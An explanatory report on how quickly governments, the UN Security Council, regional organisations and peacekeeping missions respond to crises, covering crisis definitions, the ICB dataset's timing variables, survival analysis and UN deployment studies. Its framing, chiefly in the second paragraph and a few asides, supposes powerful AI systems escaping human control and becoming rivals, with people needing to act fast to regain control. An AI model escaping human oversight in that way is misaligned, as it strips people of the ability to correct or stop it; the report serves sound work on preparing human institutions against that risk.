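# Measured response times of governments and international bodies in acute crises

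## The question and how a response time is measured

The response time of an institution is the time from the start of a crisis to the first official action meant to change its course. Researchers and investigators have measured it for cabinets under military threat, the UN Security Council, health agencies in epidemics, central banks in financial panics and regulators after accidents. Their figures range from minutes to years. Some of that spread comes from real differences between institutions, but a good deal of it arises because people choose different events as the start and end of the response.

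The speed at which governments and international bodies respond to crises would matter if several powerful AI systems were no longer under reliable human control and became rivals. Their conflict might give people an opening, a limited period in which to regain information, leverage or control. For example, one system might expose what another had hidden, or need human help against it. The value of such an opening depends on how long it lasts and how fast human institutions move. An opening of two days is of little use to a government that needs two weeks to act, and AI systems may act far faster than any committee. Past emergencies are the best guide to how fast human institutions would act.

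### What counts as a crisis

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), Hermann complained that many analysts of international crises never define "crisis", so one case history adds little to the next. He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people who must decide, leaves them only a short time before it changes and alters their choice, and takes them by surprise. He expected all three conditions together to produce a different kind of decision from any one or two of them.

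Hermann placed two decisions that took a week or less near the short end of his scale, while noting that a missile attack already in flight would leave even less time. President Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean invasion of the South on the evening of Sunday, June 25, 1950, and committed American ground troops early that Friday. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy held his first meeting on a Tuesday and proclaimed the naval blockade the following Tuesday. His advisers felt pressed because the Soviet missiles would be far more dangerous to remove once they were ready to fire.

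The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), a dataset of 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, uses a different definition. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) consider a state to be in crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of fighting. The trigger is the event that leads them to perceive all three.

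Michael Brecher explained why he departed from Hermann's definition of a crisis in a 1979 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management*. He dropped surprise because leaders often see a crisis coming. Neither the Soviet moves in Berlin in 1961 nor Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in May 1967 surprised the governments they threatened. He changed "short" time to "finite" time because the Berlin crisis lasted three months and the 1967 crisis three weeks, and even then Israel's leaders were willing to wait another week or two. They felt pressure because they knew they could not put off the choice forever. By 1980, Hermann no longer treated surprise as a necessary condition, as Brecher and Wilkenfeld (1982) point out in *Crises in World Politics*.

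Brecher considered the likelihood of fighting his most important addition to the definition of a crisis. This criterion suits a study of states and war, but it excludes epidemics, bank runs and reactor accidents, which can be just as serious and urgent. Comparing a health agency with a cabinet requires only the elements that both definitions share, a serious threat and limited time to respond.

Surprise affects how fast leaders respond, even if it does not belong in the definition. Hermann expected the fastest decisions where leaders had foreseen a threat and already had a plan. His example is the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. By early April, the American general Lucius Clay had sent Washington a proposal for an airlift. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic on June 24, he called for the airlift to start the next day. Counting only from June 24 gives a one-day response and leaves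 out the planning that made it possible.

Brecher also distinguished "crisis time" from "clock time". When 48 hours are available, a problem that takes 24 hours to resolve causes little strain, while one that takes 96 hours causes a great deal. Similarly, whether a government's response time of five days is fast or slow depends on how long the opening between AI systems lasts.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

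A single figure for response time can hide quite different failures. One agency misses the crisis for weeks. Another sees it at once and then argues, or agrees on a plan and has no aircraft to carry it out. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, therefore times three stages separately, and tries the method out on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa:

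- **Noticing time** runs from the start of an event until the responsible officials recognise it as a crisis.
- **Decision time** runs from that recognition until the body with authority chooses a course of action.
- **Implementation time** runs from the decision until it takes effect in the world.

Response time, as defined above, often ends partway through the last stage. An order to send troops counts as an official action on the day a minister signs it, even if the troops land a week later.

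Brecher's model of how states behave in a crisis has the same first half: a trigger, the leaders' perception of it, a search for information and options, and then a choice. The model treats what happens when officials carry out the choice only as feedback, which may change the situation and set off another round. Measurements in that tradition tend to stop at the choice, which would be a serious omission for an opening between AI systems. If a cabinet decides on day two to disconnect a data centre, but the opening closes on day four and the engineers finish on day six, the decision has achieved nothing.

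Timing the stages doesn't capture how much the measures organisations take differ in weight, so a study that relied on timing alone might rank an organisation fastest simply because it issues press statements quickly. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* therefore also takes account of each measure's precision and obligation. In the study of international rules, precision usually means how exactly a measure lays down who must do what, and obligation means how far it binds them. A spokeswoman's expression of concern is low on both, while an order that a named airport close at noon is high on both. Some measures are high on only one. A health agency may recommend that three listed airports screen passengers for fever but leave them free to ignore it, and a treaty may bind its members to something as vague as "cooperation".

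### Where the clock starts and stops

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of end points.

- March 1, 06:00: A factory begins to leak solvent into a river above a city's waterworks.
- March 1, 07:00: A sensor logs the solvent, but nobody reads the log.
- March 3, 09:00: A chemist at the water regulator reads the log and alerts the director, who declares an emergency.
- March 3, 09:20: A spokesman tells reporters that the regulator is looking into the matter.
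- March 6, 09:00: The regulator orders the factory to close its outfall.
- May 20, 09:00: The factory, having lost an appeal in court, closes it.

The regulator can truthfully say it reacted within 20 minutes of learning about the leak. The order came five days and three hours after the leak began, and solvent flowed into the river for 80 days. Noticing the leak took 51 hours, deciding what to do took another 72 hours, and implementing the decision took 75 days. The response time is the five days and three hours from the leak to the order, because the earlier reaction was a spokesman's remark that was not meant to change anything.

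An official inquiry would probably measure the response time from 07:00 on March 1, when someone could first have acted on the sensor's warning. The time from a usable warning to action on it is called the warning lag, which matters most in the study of surprise attacks.

The start of a crisis is usually harder to date than the end. Many crises, unlike a leak, have no physical beginning, and Eijking (2026), in *Time frames*, stresses how far a crisis depends on somebody labelling it one. Governments have long treated poverty as an enduring problem, although it has many features of an emergency, while Swiss watchmakers spoke of a "quartz crisis" when a new technology gave everybody else cheap and accurate watches. Eijking adds that closer monitoring reveals more events that officials can present as crises. This can distort measurements, because an organisation that installs better sensors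 will start its clock earlier and may look slower on paper even though it now acts sooner.

Measuring response time from when leaders perceive a trigger avoids some of the argument over labels, but it leaves out the time they took to notice the trigger and any event they never recognised as a crisis. Governments also enter the same crisis at different times. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003) dates a whole international crisis from the trigger for the earliest state in it. If response times were measured from that date, a neighbour that felt threatened only two weeks later would seem to have taken two weeks longer to respond than it did.

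### Medians, unfinished cases and the hazard rate

Averages can also mislead. If governments acted after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 720 days in five crises, the mean is 146 days, which is far from all five response times. The median, or middle value, is 3 days. But people with a week to use an opportunity would most like to know how many governments acted within seven days. Four of the five did, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

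Some cases have no measured response time because observation ended before the government acted. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, and only a minimum waiting time is known for them. Suppose a researcher follows ten governments, each facing a different crisis, for 30 days. Six act, on days 1, 2, 2, 4, 9 and 20, and four have still not acted when the 30 days end. The median response time is 3 days if the researcher drops those four, but between 9 and 20 days if they are included, because the fifth-fastest of the ten governments took 9 days and the sixth-fastest took 20. Dropping them would therefore make the governments seem several times faster than they were. The researcher cannot calculate the mean for all ten, since four of the waits have no known end.

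Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for the time until an event, and it uses the unfinished cases along with the finished ones. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens at a given moment if it has not happened yet. With daily records the estimate is simple:

hazard on a given day = responses that day ÷ cases still waiting when the day began

In the ten crises above, one of the ten governments acts on day 1, a hazard of 10%. Two of the remaining nine act on day 2 (22%), none act on day 3, and one of the remaining seven acts on day 4 (14%). Multiplying the chances of not acting on each day (9/10 × 7/9 × 1 × 6/7) gives a 60% chance that a government is still waiting after day 4.

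The method is useful when observations end at different times. If an eleventh crisis had an archive that ended after day 3 with no response, it would count among the waiting cases for those three days and then leave the calculation. This works only if the reason the observation ended is unrelated to how soon a response was coming. If the archive ended because the crisis was over and no response was needed, the estimate will be wrong.

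A hazard rate can be used to calculate the chance of a response before an opening closes. If the rate is a steady 10% a day, the chance of a response within three days is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the cumulative chance passes one half on the seventh day. Real hazard rates may change over time. A rising rate would suggest that pressure builds until somebody acts. A falling rate might mean that governments that don't act in the first days lose interest or settle into inaction. It might also result only from mixing quick and slow institutions in the sample, since the quick ones respond first and those yet to respond are increasingly the slow ones.

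### What different records can time

Each kind of evidence measures response time from an event that its compilers could date. Hardt (2009) compared regional organisations and measured the time from the demand for a peace operation to its supply, which includes both decision and implementation. In *Ebola*, Busby, Grépin and Youde (2016) report that the World Health Organization was officially notified of the outbreak in March 2014 and declared an international emergency in early August. Counting from the first infection would give a longer delay. Records also differ in precision. A market log can be exact to a fraction of a second, whereas a dataset of historical crises counts in whole days and cannot be used to distinguish a response within the hour from one that took until evening.

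The table gives the most common end points, though individual studies depart from them.

| Kind of evidence | Clock usually starts when | Clock usually stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets of international crises | leaders perceive the trigger | the state settles on its main response |
| Studies of the Security Council and regional organisations | a crisis breaks out, or someone asks for a peace operation | the body adopts a measure, or the operation deploys |
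| Outbreak records | the first infection occurs, or a health agency receives a report | the agency declares an emergency, or help arrives |
| Tapes and minutes of Cold War crisis groups | leaders receive the news or first meet | they choose a course |
| Inquiries into surprise attacks | a usable warning arrives | leaders or commanders act on it |
| Accident investigations | the physical failure begins | operators or officials take protective action |
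| Market records | prices begin to move abnormally | trading halts, or regulators change the rules |
| Records of financial panics | a run or a market freeze begins | the authorities lend, guarantee or intervene |
| Simulations and exercises | the organisers present the scenario | the players decide |
| Reports of AI incidents | a system takes its first unintended action | its developer contains it or tells the authorities |

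## Datasets of international crises: how many days states take to respond

The International Crisis Behavior Project has recorded how many days individual governments took to respond to military threats since 1918. Version 16 of its data has two main files. One has a row for each of 512 international crises. The other has 1,131 rows, one for each "crisis actor", a state whose leaders saw themselves as in crisis. For example, when German battalions marched into the demilitarised Rhineland on March 7, 1936, they set off one international crisis and a separate foreign policy crisis for each of seven states: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France, Poland, Romania, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Response times are in the second file because governments can respond to the same event at different speeds.

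To code a state's crisis, researchers first look for the trigger in its leaders' own words, such as speeches, diaries and memoirs. They record the day the leaders perceived it and sort it into one of nine types, ranging from verbal acts to open violence. Idi Amin's 1976 announcement that large parts of Kenya historically belonged to Uganda was a verbal trigger. They then identify the major response, the action that best sums up what the state did. Finally, they date the end of the crisis, when the leaders' sense of threat, time pressure and the likelihood of war falls back towards its usual level.

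### The variable for elapsed time

The variable for response time is TRGRESRA. In their 2003 codebook, Brecher and Wilkenfeld define it as the number of days from a state's perception of the trigger to its major response, counting the day of the trigger as day 1:

TRGRESRA = date of major response − date of perceived trigger + 1

A state that responds on the same day therefore scores 1, and one that responds a week later scores 8. Forgetting to subtract the extra day makes little difference to a long response time, but it doubles a response time of one day.

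Counting in whole days also makes the fastest responses hard to compare. A government that learns of an attack at 23:50 and orders a counter-attack at 00:10 scores 2, although it took only 20 minutes. A government that learns of an attack at 00:10 and gives the order at 23:50 the same day scores 1, although it took nearly 24 hours.

TRGRESRA can also differ from response time as defined earlier, which ends with the first official action meant to change the course of the crisis. When a state takes several steps, coders date the most important one, which may not be the first. A government that imposes an embargo on day 2 and invades on day 9 has a response time of one day, but its TRGRESRA value may well be 9.

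Coders use the day on which leaders formulated the response or, if that is unknown, the day they carried it out. TRGRESRA therefore mainly measures decision time, but it includes some implementation time in the cases where the first date is missing. Secretive governments are probably overrepresented in those cases. If so, a comparison of democracies with dictatorships would make the dictatorships look slower than they were.

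Some states never respond. Brecher and Wilkenfeld give the example of Czechoslovakia, which surrendered in March 1939 after Hitler told President Hácha that German troops had already occupied one Czech city and stood ready along the border. They list inaction as a type of major response, but their definition of TRGRESRA has no rule for counting the days in such a case. Treating these states as right-censored isn't ideal, because a crisis that ends in surrender ends when the state is no longer going to respond.

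Two companion variables time the rest of the crisis. TRGTERRA runs from the perceived trigger to the end of the crisis for that state, and RESTERRA from the major response to the end. Each counts its starting day as day 1, so if all the dates are exact:

TRGTERRA = TRGRESRA + RESTERRA − 1

A researcher can use these variables to calculate how much of the crisis remained when a state responded, a rough measure of Brecher's "crisis time". If a state scores 6 in a crisis that lasted 7 days, it may have acted almost too late, or its action may have ended the crisis.

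### Four cases from trigger to response

Published figures for the median of TRGRESRA, or for the share of states that responded within a day or a week, are hard to find, as are breakdowns by type of trigger, regime or level of violence. Anyone can calculate them from the project's files, which are free to download. The latest version is the best one to use. *A Study of Crisis* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1997) covered 895 actor cases up to 1994, and later releases have added more than 200 and revised some of the old ones.

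The table applies the TRGRESRA rule to four well-documented crises. The trigger dates and the date of Guinea's response come from Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook, and the other response dates come from the general historical record. The project's coders may have chosen a different action as the major response.

| State and trigger | Response | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea: mercenaries invade from Portuguese Guinea, November 22, 1970 | Fights back and asks the UN for troops, November 22 | 1 |
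| Britain: Kuwait asks for help against an expected Iraqi attack, June 30, 1961 | Lands troops in Kuwait, July 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Iraq and Jordan: Egypt and Syria proclaim their union, February 1, 1958 | Proclaim a federation of their own, February 14 | 14 |
| Britain: Egypt nationalises the Suez Canal, July 26, 1956 | Prepares for war from July 27 and bombs Egypt from October 31 | 2, 92 or 98 |

Four hand-picked cases can't show what is typical, but the last one shows how much a score can depend on the coder's judgement. The British cabinet met the day after Egypt nationalised the canal, agreed to use force if necessary and ordered preparations. If that was the major response, Britain scores 2. But a coder could reasonably decide that the major response was the attack on Egypt. The cabinet agreed on October 25 to intervene if Israel attacked Egypt, which gives a score of 92, and British aircraft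 began bombing on October 31, which gives 98. The codebook gives preference to the date a response was formulated, which favours 92 over 98, but it doesn't settle whether the July decision or the October attack was the more important response.

The low score would suit a study of how soon a cabinet can agree on a policy, while a study of how soon a government can use military force would need the high one. Even the high score overstates the time Britain needed, because Britain spent part of those three months on diplomacy.

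### Who decides, and how the first moves go

The project's SIZEDU variable records the size of the group that formulated the major response. A small group has one to four people, a medium one five to ten and a large one more than ten. Only political leaders are counted, so a president who listens to 20 advisers and then decides alone counts as a small group. Syria had a small group during a crisis over Lebanon in February 1978, Greece a medium one when Italy invaded Albania in 1939, and Sweden a large one in the Catalina affair of 1952, when Soviet fighters shot down Swedish aircraft. Another variable separates standing bodies such as cabinets from groups that leaders put together for the crisis.

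A researcher could test whether small groups decide faster by comparing the size of the decision-making group (SIZEDU) with the response time (TRGRESRA). Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because leaders who are short of time may consult fewer colleagues. Urgency could therefore explain both the small group and the quick decision.

There is some reason to doubt that regime type has much effect on speed, although elections and legislatures might be expected to slow a government down. Boyer and Trumbore (2000), in *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, compared types of regime across the 895 cases then available and found that democracies behaved much like other states in the early stages of a crisis. The initial effect of the trigger, and the cycle of action and reaction that followed, masked the differences between regimes, which appeared only over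 the crisis as a whole. But the study examined the use and extent of violence, and democracies and dictatorships could use similar amounts of force and still take different lengths of time to decide on it.

In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, a report for a project supporting US Strategic Command, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analysed all 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 as sequences of three moves: a challenger's trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. They examined what made a state more likely to use violence in the second and third moves. States were more likely to answer in kind, whether by escalating or by holding back, when the stakes were low. A crisis was most likely to stay peaceful when a state avoided violence itself, could show that it was strong and determined, and faced an adversary for whom fighting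 would be costly.

Their argument also suggests that a low TRGRESRA is not always a success. Early in a crisis, neither side knows clearly what the other will tolerate. A state that turns to violence quickly may make its threats more believable, but it also makes the adversary doubt that it would keep to a settlement. A government that waits a few days may therefore get a better outcome than one that strikes within hours.

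### Sequences of moves within a crisis

TRGRESRA provides only one interval per state, even in a crisis with dozens of moves. Douglass and colleagues (2022) introduced a more detailed dataset, International Crisis Behavior Events (ICBe), which breaks the project's written case histories into individual moves, recording who did what to whom, when, where and how. It covers more than 470 crises between 1918 and 2017 and includes statements as well as physical actions. A researcher could use it to measure the gap between a threat and the reply, and between the reply and the next move, to see whether the gaps shrink as a crisis escalates.

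Human coders produced the original data. In *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026), a volume edited by Jonathan Wilkenfeld, Kyle Beardsley and Patrick James, some of the same researchers combine those data with events that a large language model extracted. Both methods depend on the case histories, so if a historian left out a move or dated it only to "early May", neither a person nor a model can recover the timing from that text.

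Daily totals can mislead researchers even when every move is recorded. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, studied United Nations records of attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, which are precise to five minutes. Attacks averaged about four a day, but almost a quarter of days had none. They report that Israel responded to the previous attack after about 40 minutes on average, and militants in Gaza after about 50. These figures are probably medians, because Israel took more than a day in 8% of cases, which would by itself push the mean to nearly two hours.

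These responses are far faster than those of a cabinet facing a new crisis, but the comparison would be unfair because both sides had been fighting for years and presumably had weapons ready, targets chosen and commanders authorised to fire. The records are better evidence of how fast an organisation can act when it has already made most of the decisions.

Researchers on the Israel-Gaza conflict have usually grouped the violence by day and fitted a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each side's violence today from both sides' violence on previous days. When Klinenberg and colleagues fitted this model to daily data using the previous 14 days, Israel appeared to inflict more damage than usual for nearly 30 days after a Gazan attack. Yet 99% of violent episodes lasted less than 30 days, and the median episode lasted less than one day.

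They argue that the daily grouping can produce this kind of mismatch. In their own model, each attack is a response to the one just before it, however long the gap:

damage inflicted = α₀ + α₁ × damage just suffered + random error

If α₁ is positive, a side responds to heavier attacks with heavier attacks of its own. Klinenberg and colleagues show mathematically that grouping the attacks by day can make a side's reaction look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its sign.

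An invented example illustrates the reversal. Every second day, side A opens with an attack that does 8 units of damage. Side B replies within the hour with 4, A answers with 2 and B with 1. The next day is quiet. Each reply is half as strong as the attack before it, so α₁ is 0.5. The daily totals are 10 for A and 5 for B on violent days, and 0 for both on quiet days. B's total is therefore 0 on the day after A inflicts 10, and 5 on the day after A inflicts nothing. Estimating B's reaction from A's total the day before gives −0.5, as if A's attacks made B less violent.

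Klinenberg and colleagues also simulated conflicts in which each side reacted only to the last attack. When they grouped the simulated attacks into fixed periods, the standard model estimated effects lasting many periods. In the real data, the distortion seems to come mainly from actions that last several days, such as ground incursions and long rocket barrages. They found little evidence that it came from either side deliberately waiting to respond.

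TRGRESRA avoids this problem because it measures the time between two events instead of totaling events within a fixed period. The problem could arise with ICBe if a researcher turned its sequences into daily or weekly totals.

### Missing time and missing crises

TRGRESRA starts counting when leaders perceive the trigger, so it excludes the time taken to notice the threat. In 1970, intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba triggered a crisis for the United States. The project dates the trigger to September 16, although construction must have begun earlier. Had American intelligence taken another month to spot it, the trigger would have come a month later, and an equally quick decision would have received the same score. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in an opening between AI systems, which people might not notice until it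 was nearly over.

Some dates are also imprecise. If coders cannot establish the day of the trigger, they record only the month and year and calculate the elapsed time from the closest approximation. An error of a few days hardly matters in a crisis that lasted months, but it can ruin a comparison between states that responded within a week. Other dates are wrong. The 2003 codebook, for example, illustrates the date of a major response with China's massive attack on India along their disputed frontier, which it dates to January 23, 1963. China launched that offensive on October 20, 1962, and had announced a ceasefire by late November.

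The data lack response times for some governments that were deeply involved in a crisis. According to the International Crisis Behavior Project, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999) used an earlier version of the data to identify 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the crises in that period. In a one-sided crisis, one state believes it is in crisis because of something an adversary said or did, but the adversary does not believe that it is in crisis too. The adversary has no trigger date and therefore no response time, however quickly or slowly it acted.

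The main data omit any event that no government perceived as a crisis. A dataset of near crises by Iakhnis and James (2019) fills part of this gap. It covers disputes that fell just short of the project's definition of a crisis, typically because leaders did not think fighting was likely. Researchers can compare these disputes with full crises, which reduces the bias from studying only the threats that leaders took most seriously. But even this dataset includes a dispute only if a government saw some threat in it, so a danger that every government overlooked would appear in neither dataset.

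## Statistical studies of the UN Security Council and regional organisations

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but it needs at least nine of its fifteen member governments to agree, whereas a single government facing a military threat needs only its own leaders to agree on a response. Five of the Council's members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Researchers have measured how long civil wars last before the Council discusses them, and how long peacekeepers take to arrive after the Council authorises their deployment.

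### How a crisis reaches the Council

In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) describe the procedure for calling a Council meeting. Any state, whether or not it is a Council member, can bring a situation to the Council's attention, as can other UN bodies and the Secretary-General. The Council's president, a post that rotates every month, is then supposed to call a meeting within fourteen days. In practice the president consults the other members first and may hold back if they seem divided.

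Members who object to discussing a matter can demand a vote on the agenda. Adopting the agenda takes nine votes, and because the vote is procedural, the permanent members cannot veto it. The Council discussed Zimbabwe in July 2005 and Myanmar in September 2006 even though China and Russia had voted against both meetings.

The veto matters at the next stage, because a resolution needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. A permanent member can abstain or stay away without blocking it. The Council could act on Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

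These rules let the Council meet within hours if nine members want it to, but they set no deadline for a resolution. If the members cannot agree, the matter remains unresolved.

### How long civil wars wait

Binder and Golub measured how long the UN Security Council took to hold its first formal meeting about civil conflicts after the Cold War. Their data cover 145 conflicts, which they divided into 276 episodes because fighting often dies down and flares up again. They count from the date an episode becomes active, a threshold based on 25 deaths in a year, or from January 1, 1990, if fighting was already under way by then. They treat an episode as right-censored if the fighting subsided before such a meeting or if none had taken place by January 1, 2017.

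Just under 30% of the episodes reached the Council's agenda. The average wait was just over three years, but the Council took up many conflicts immediately. It held a formal meeting on Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict. It took more than ten years to take up Uganda's civil war, and about twenty to take up the war between north and south Sudan.

The three-year average includes conflicts that had not reached the agenda by the start of 2017, which Binder and Golub treated as if they had reached it that day. The longest waits, of about 27 years, span the entire study period, so they almost certainly belong to conflicts that the Council had never formally discussed. The average is therefore not the usual delay for conflicts that the Council did take up, or a forecast for a new one. Most episodes never led to a meeting, so they have no waiting time to measure.

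The more useful results concern the hazard rate, here the daily chance that a waiting conflict reaches the agenda. Binder and Golub estimated these with Cox models, a type of survival analysis that measures how much a circumstance raises or lowers the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes over time:

hazard with the circumstance = hazard without it × e^coefficient

For a conflict in a country that borders a permanent member, the coefficient is −1.621, which means the hazard of reaching the agenda is about 80% lower than for an otherwise similar conflict elsewhere (e^−1.621 ≈ 0.20). For example, if a conflict in a country that borders no permanent member had a steady 10% chance of reaching the agenda each month, it would have a 72% chance of reaching it within a year. For a similar conflict in a country that borders a permanent member, the monthly chance would be about 2% and the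 chance within a year about 22%.

| Circumstance | Change in the hazard of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|
| One permanent member has an alliance with the country | No clear effect for 190 days, then 63% lower |
| Two or more permanent members have alliances with it | About 70% lower |
| A permanent member borders it | 80% lower |
| Permanent members supply it with more arms | 89% lower |
| Permanent members trade more with it | No effect in the first week, 78% lower after a month, 94% lower after a year |
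| Four or more elected members have alliances with it | 214% higher |
| More civilians die (212 more in a year) | About 67% higher |
| More refugees flee (256,000 more) | No clear effect for a few weeks, 37–58% higher after a year |

The rows for arms, trade, deaths and refugees show the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much cases vary.

Permanent members seem to want the UN kept out of conflicts in which they have a stake, and they often succeed even without a veto. By contrast, the Security Council takes up conflicts involving elected members' allies sooner. Civilian deaths also lead it to take up a conflict sooner, although the permanent members' interests have a stronger effect. When Binder and Golub replaced civilian deaths with all battle deaths, they found no clear effect.

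The percentages can't be combined, because a neighbour is often also an ally, an arms customer and a trading partner. Binder and Golub therefore put each kind of tie in a separate model. If a conflict is on China's border in a country that buys Chinese arms, the two reductions don't both apply in full.

These figures are also a poor measure of how fast the Council can move. India, for example, wants the Kashmir conflict kept off the agenda. If the Council goes decades without discussing such a conflict, it may well be because enough of its members prefer not to. The study excludes wars between states, where the Council may behave differently, and counts only formal meetings, not any earlier private talks. A formal meeting is only a step towards a decision, so it would not count as a response in the sense used for governments.

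### Meeting, resolving and changing events

Individual cases show how much the measured response time depends on which of these steps is used as the endpoint. The table uses the local date for the start of each crisis and takes the other dates from the Council's resolutions and the general historical record.

| Crisis | Time to first meeting | Time to first resolution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
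| North Korea invades the South, June 25, 1950 | About a day | About a day (Resolution 82, calling for withdrawal) | UN forces drove the invaders back about three months later |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, August 2, 1990 | About half a day | About half a day (Resolution 660, demanding withdrawal) | A US-led coalition drove Iraq out nearly seven months later |
| Mass killing begins in Rwanda, April 7, 1994 | Same day | 14 days (Resolution 912, shrinking the UN force) | Resolution 918 enlarged the force after 40 days, but only about a tenth of the troops were there in late July |
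| Al-Qaeda attacks the United States, September 11, 2001 | 1 day | 1 day (Resolution 1368, condemning the attacks) | Resolution 1373 ordered states to freeze terrorists' funds after 17 days |
| Hamas attacks Israel, October 7, 2023 | 1 day | 39 days (Resolution 2712, calling for pauses in the fighting in Gaza) | A pause began on November 24, after talks outside the Council |
| M23 rebels enter Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, January 27, 2025 | Met the day before | 25 days (Resolution 2773, demanding withdrawal) | The rebels still held the city at the end of the year |
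| Israel attacks Iran, June 13, 2025 | Same day | None before the ceasefire | A ceasefire began on June 24 |
| The United States attacks Venezuela and seizes its president, January 3, 2026 | 2 days | None that month | The president pleaded not guilty in a New York court on January 5 |

The Security Council acted about 24 hours after the invasion of South Korea began and more quickly after the invasion of Kuwait, though both resolutions are often described as same-day responses. The invasion of South Korea began at dawn on June 25, when it was still the afternoon of June 24 in New York, so the invasion and the resolution are both dated June 25. The invasion of Kuwait began in the evening of August 1, New York time, and the Council voted early the next morning.

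The Council met within about a day in seven of these eight crises. The cases were hand-picked, so that proportion is weak evidence about crises in general, but they do show that convening a meeting rarely causes the delay. Resolutions took between half a day and 39 days, and in two cases none came in time to affect the crisis.

The first resolution after a crisis begins isn't always a response to it. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, the Council cut the UN force in the country to about 270 people. A dataset that measured response time to the first resolution would record a fairly quick response of 14 days, although that resolution left fewer peacekeepers to protect civilians. The Council decided to send more troops on May 17, but the genocide was over before most of them arrived.

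The half-day figure is a fair measure of how fast the Council could state a position, but not of how fast it could get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. Iraq ignored the demand of August 2, 1990 to withdraw and the sanctions that the Council imposed four days later. The Council authorised force on November 29, but gave Iraq until January 15, 1991 to leave. Some of that time was spent on diplomacy and some on moving a large army to the Gulf. Iraqi troops were not out of Kuwait until the end of February.

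### From a request to a regional operation

In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, Hardt (2013) measured how long regional organisations took to start peace operations. Hardt counted from when the Security Council called for an operation in a resolution, or the host country officially requested one, to when the operation began on the ground. The study covers civilian and military operations from 1991 to 2009, but not fact-finding missions.

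| Organisation | Average time from request to start |
|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 months |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 months |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 months |
| European Union | 6.17 months |

The article counts 70 operations. Hardt's later book, *Time to React*, covers the same years but only 61 operations, according to *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*, a review in The Global Observatory. A stricter definition of an operation might explain the smaller number. The difference seems to matter little, because the review gives averages of 3.8 months for the African Union and six months for the European Union, almost the same as in the article.

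The richest of the four organisations was, surprisingly, the slowest. Hardt explains this using interviews with fifty ambassadors. About 91% said that friendships with other ambassadors mattered significantly in their decisions, and 85% said that their most important negotiations took place outside formal meetings. Ambassadors at the African Union spoke informally with one another 6.6 times a week on average, compared with 5.4 times at the European Union, where a heavy schedule of official meetings left less time for informal conversation. Hardt argues that people who trust each other share information sooner and have more room to compromise, even when their governments' instructions differ.

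The evidence for the ranking is not very strong, and the evidence for the explanation is weaker still. If the European Union were no slower than the others, a gap as large as the one Hardt found would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, above the 5% researchers usually accept. The gaps between the other three are much smaller. The organisations also differ in many ways besides how often their ambassadors meet informally. The Global Observatory objects that Hardt did not account for the type of operation, since governments may think harder about sending an armed force than a handful of civilian advisers.

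The averages also leave out requests that never led to an operation, so an organisation that quickly accepted easy requests and ignored hard ones would look fast.

### From a mandate to troops on the ground

The UN has no army, so once the Security Council has authorised a peacekeeping mission, officials ask governments for troops. Each government has to approve the request, agree terms with the UN, equip its soldiers and get them to the country. In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) studied 28 missions that the Council established between 1991 and 2015. For each unit of 100 troops, they measured the number of months from the day of the mandate to the unit's arrival.

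The median unit arrived after about one month in the UN's first operation in Somalia and after more than a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Across all missions, most units arrived within a year, but a sizeable minority took longer. Lundgren and colleagues estimate that requiring parliamentary approval lowers the hazard of deployment by about 26%, which lengthens the median deployment time from four months to six.

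Those times are well outside the UN's own targets. *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment* (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna, 2021) traces how the targets became less ambitious. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed that the UN should be able to deploy a traditional peacekeeping mission fully within 30 days of the Council's resolution, and a more complex one within 90. The Secretary-General and the Council endorsed the deadlines, but within months a committee of member states had repeated them without the word "fully". Since 2015 the UN has aimed to have about 4,000 troops and police ready to deploy within 60 days, whereas the average mission in the paper's data was initially authorised to have almost 10,000 troops.

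Coleman and colleagues also tested whether UN missions that deployed quickly at first continued to do so. For 29 missions, they recorded how long the UN took to deploy a quarter of the authorised troops and how much longer it took to reach three-quarters. The correlation was only 0.04, so missions that started quickly were no more likely than others to continue quickly. Missions in the 2010s reached the first quarter sooner than earlier missions but took longer to reach three-quarters.

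Some of those missions started quickly because they took over soldiers who were already in the country. In Mali in 2013, more than 6,000 soldiers from an African force became UN peacekeepers, which gave the new mission 55% of its authorised strength. Seven months later it was still at only about half. Lundgren and colleagues left such troops out of their own data because they did not have to be deployed.

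Deploying only part of a force can be more dangerous than deploying none. Rebels in Sierra Leone took 500 peacekeepers hostage in May 2000, when UN troops were arriving slowly.

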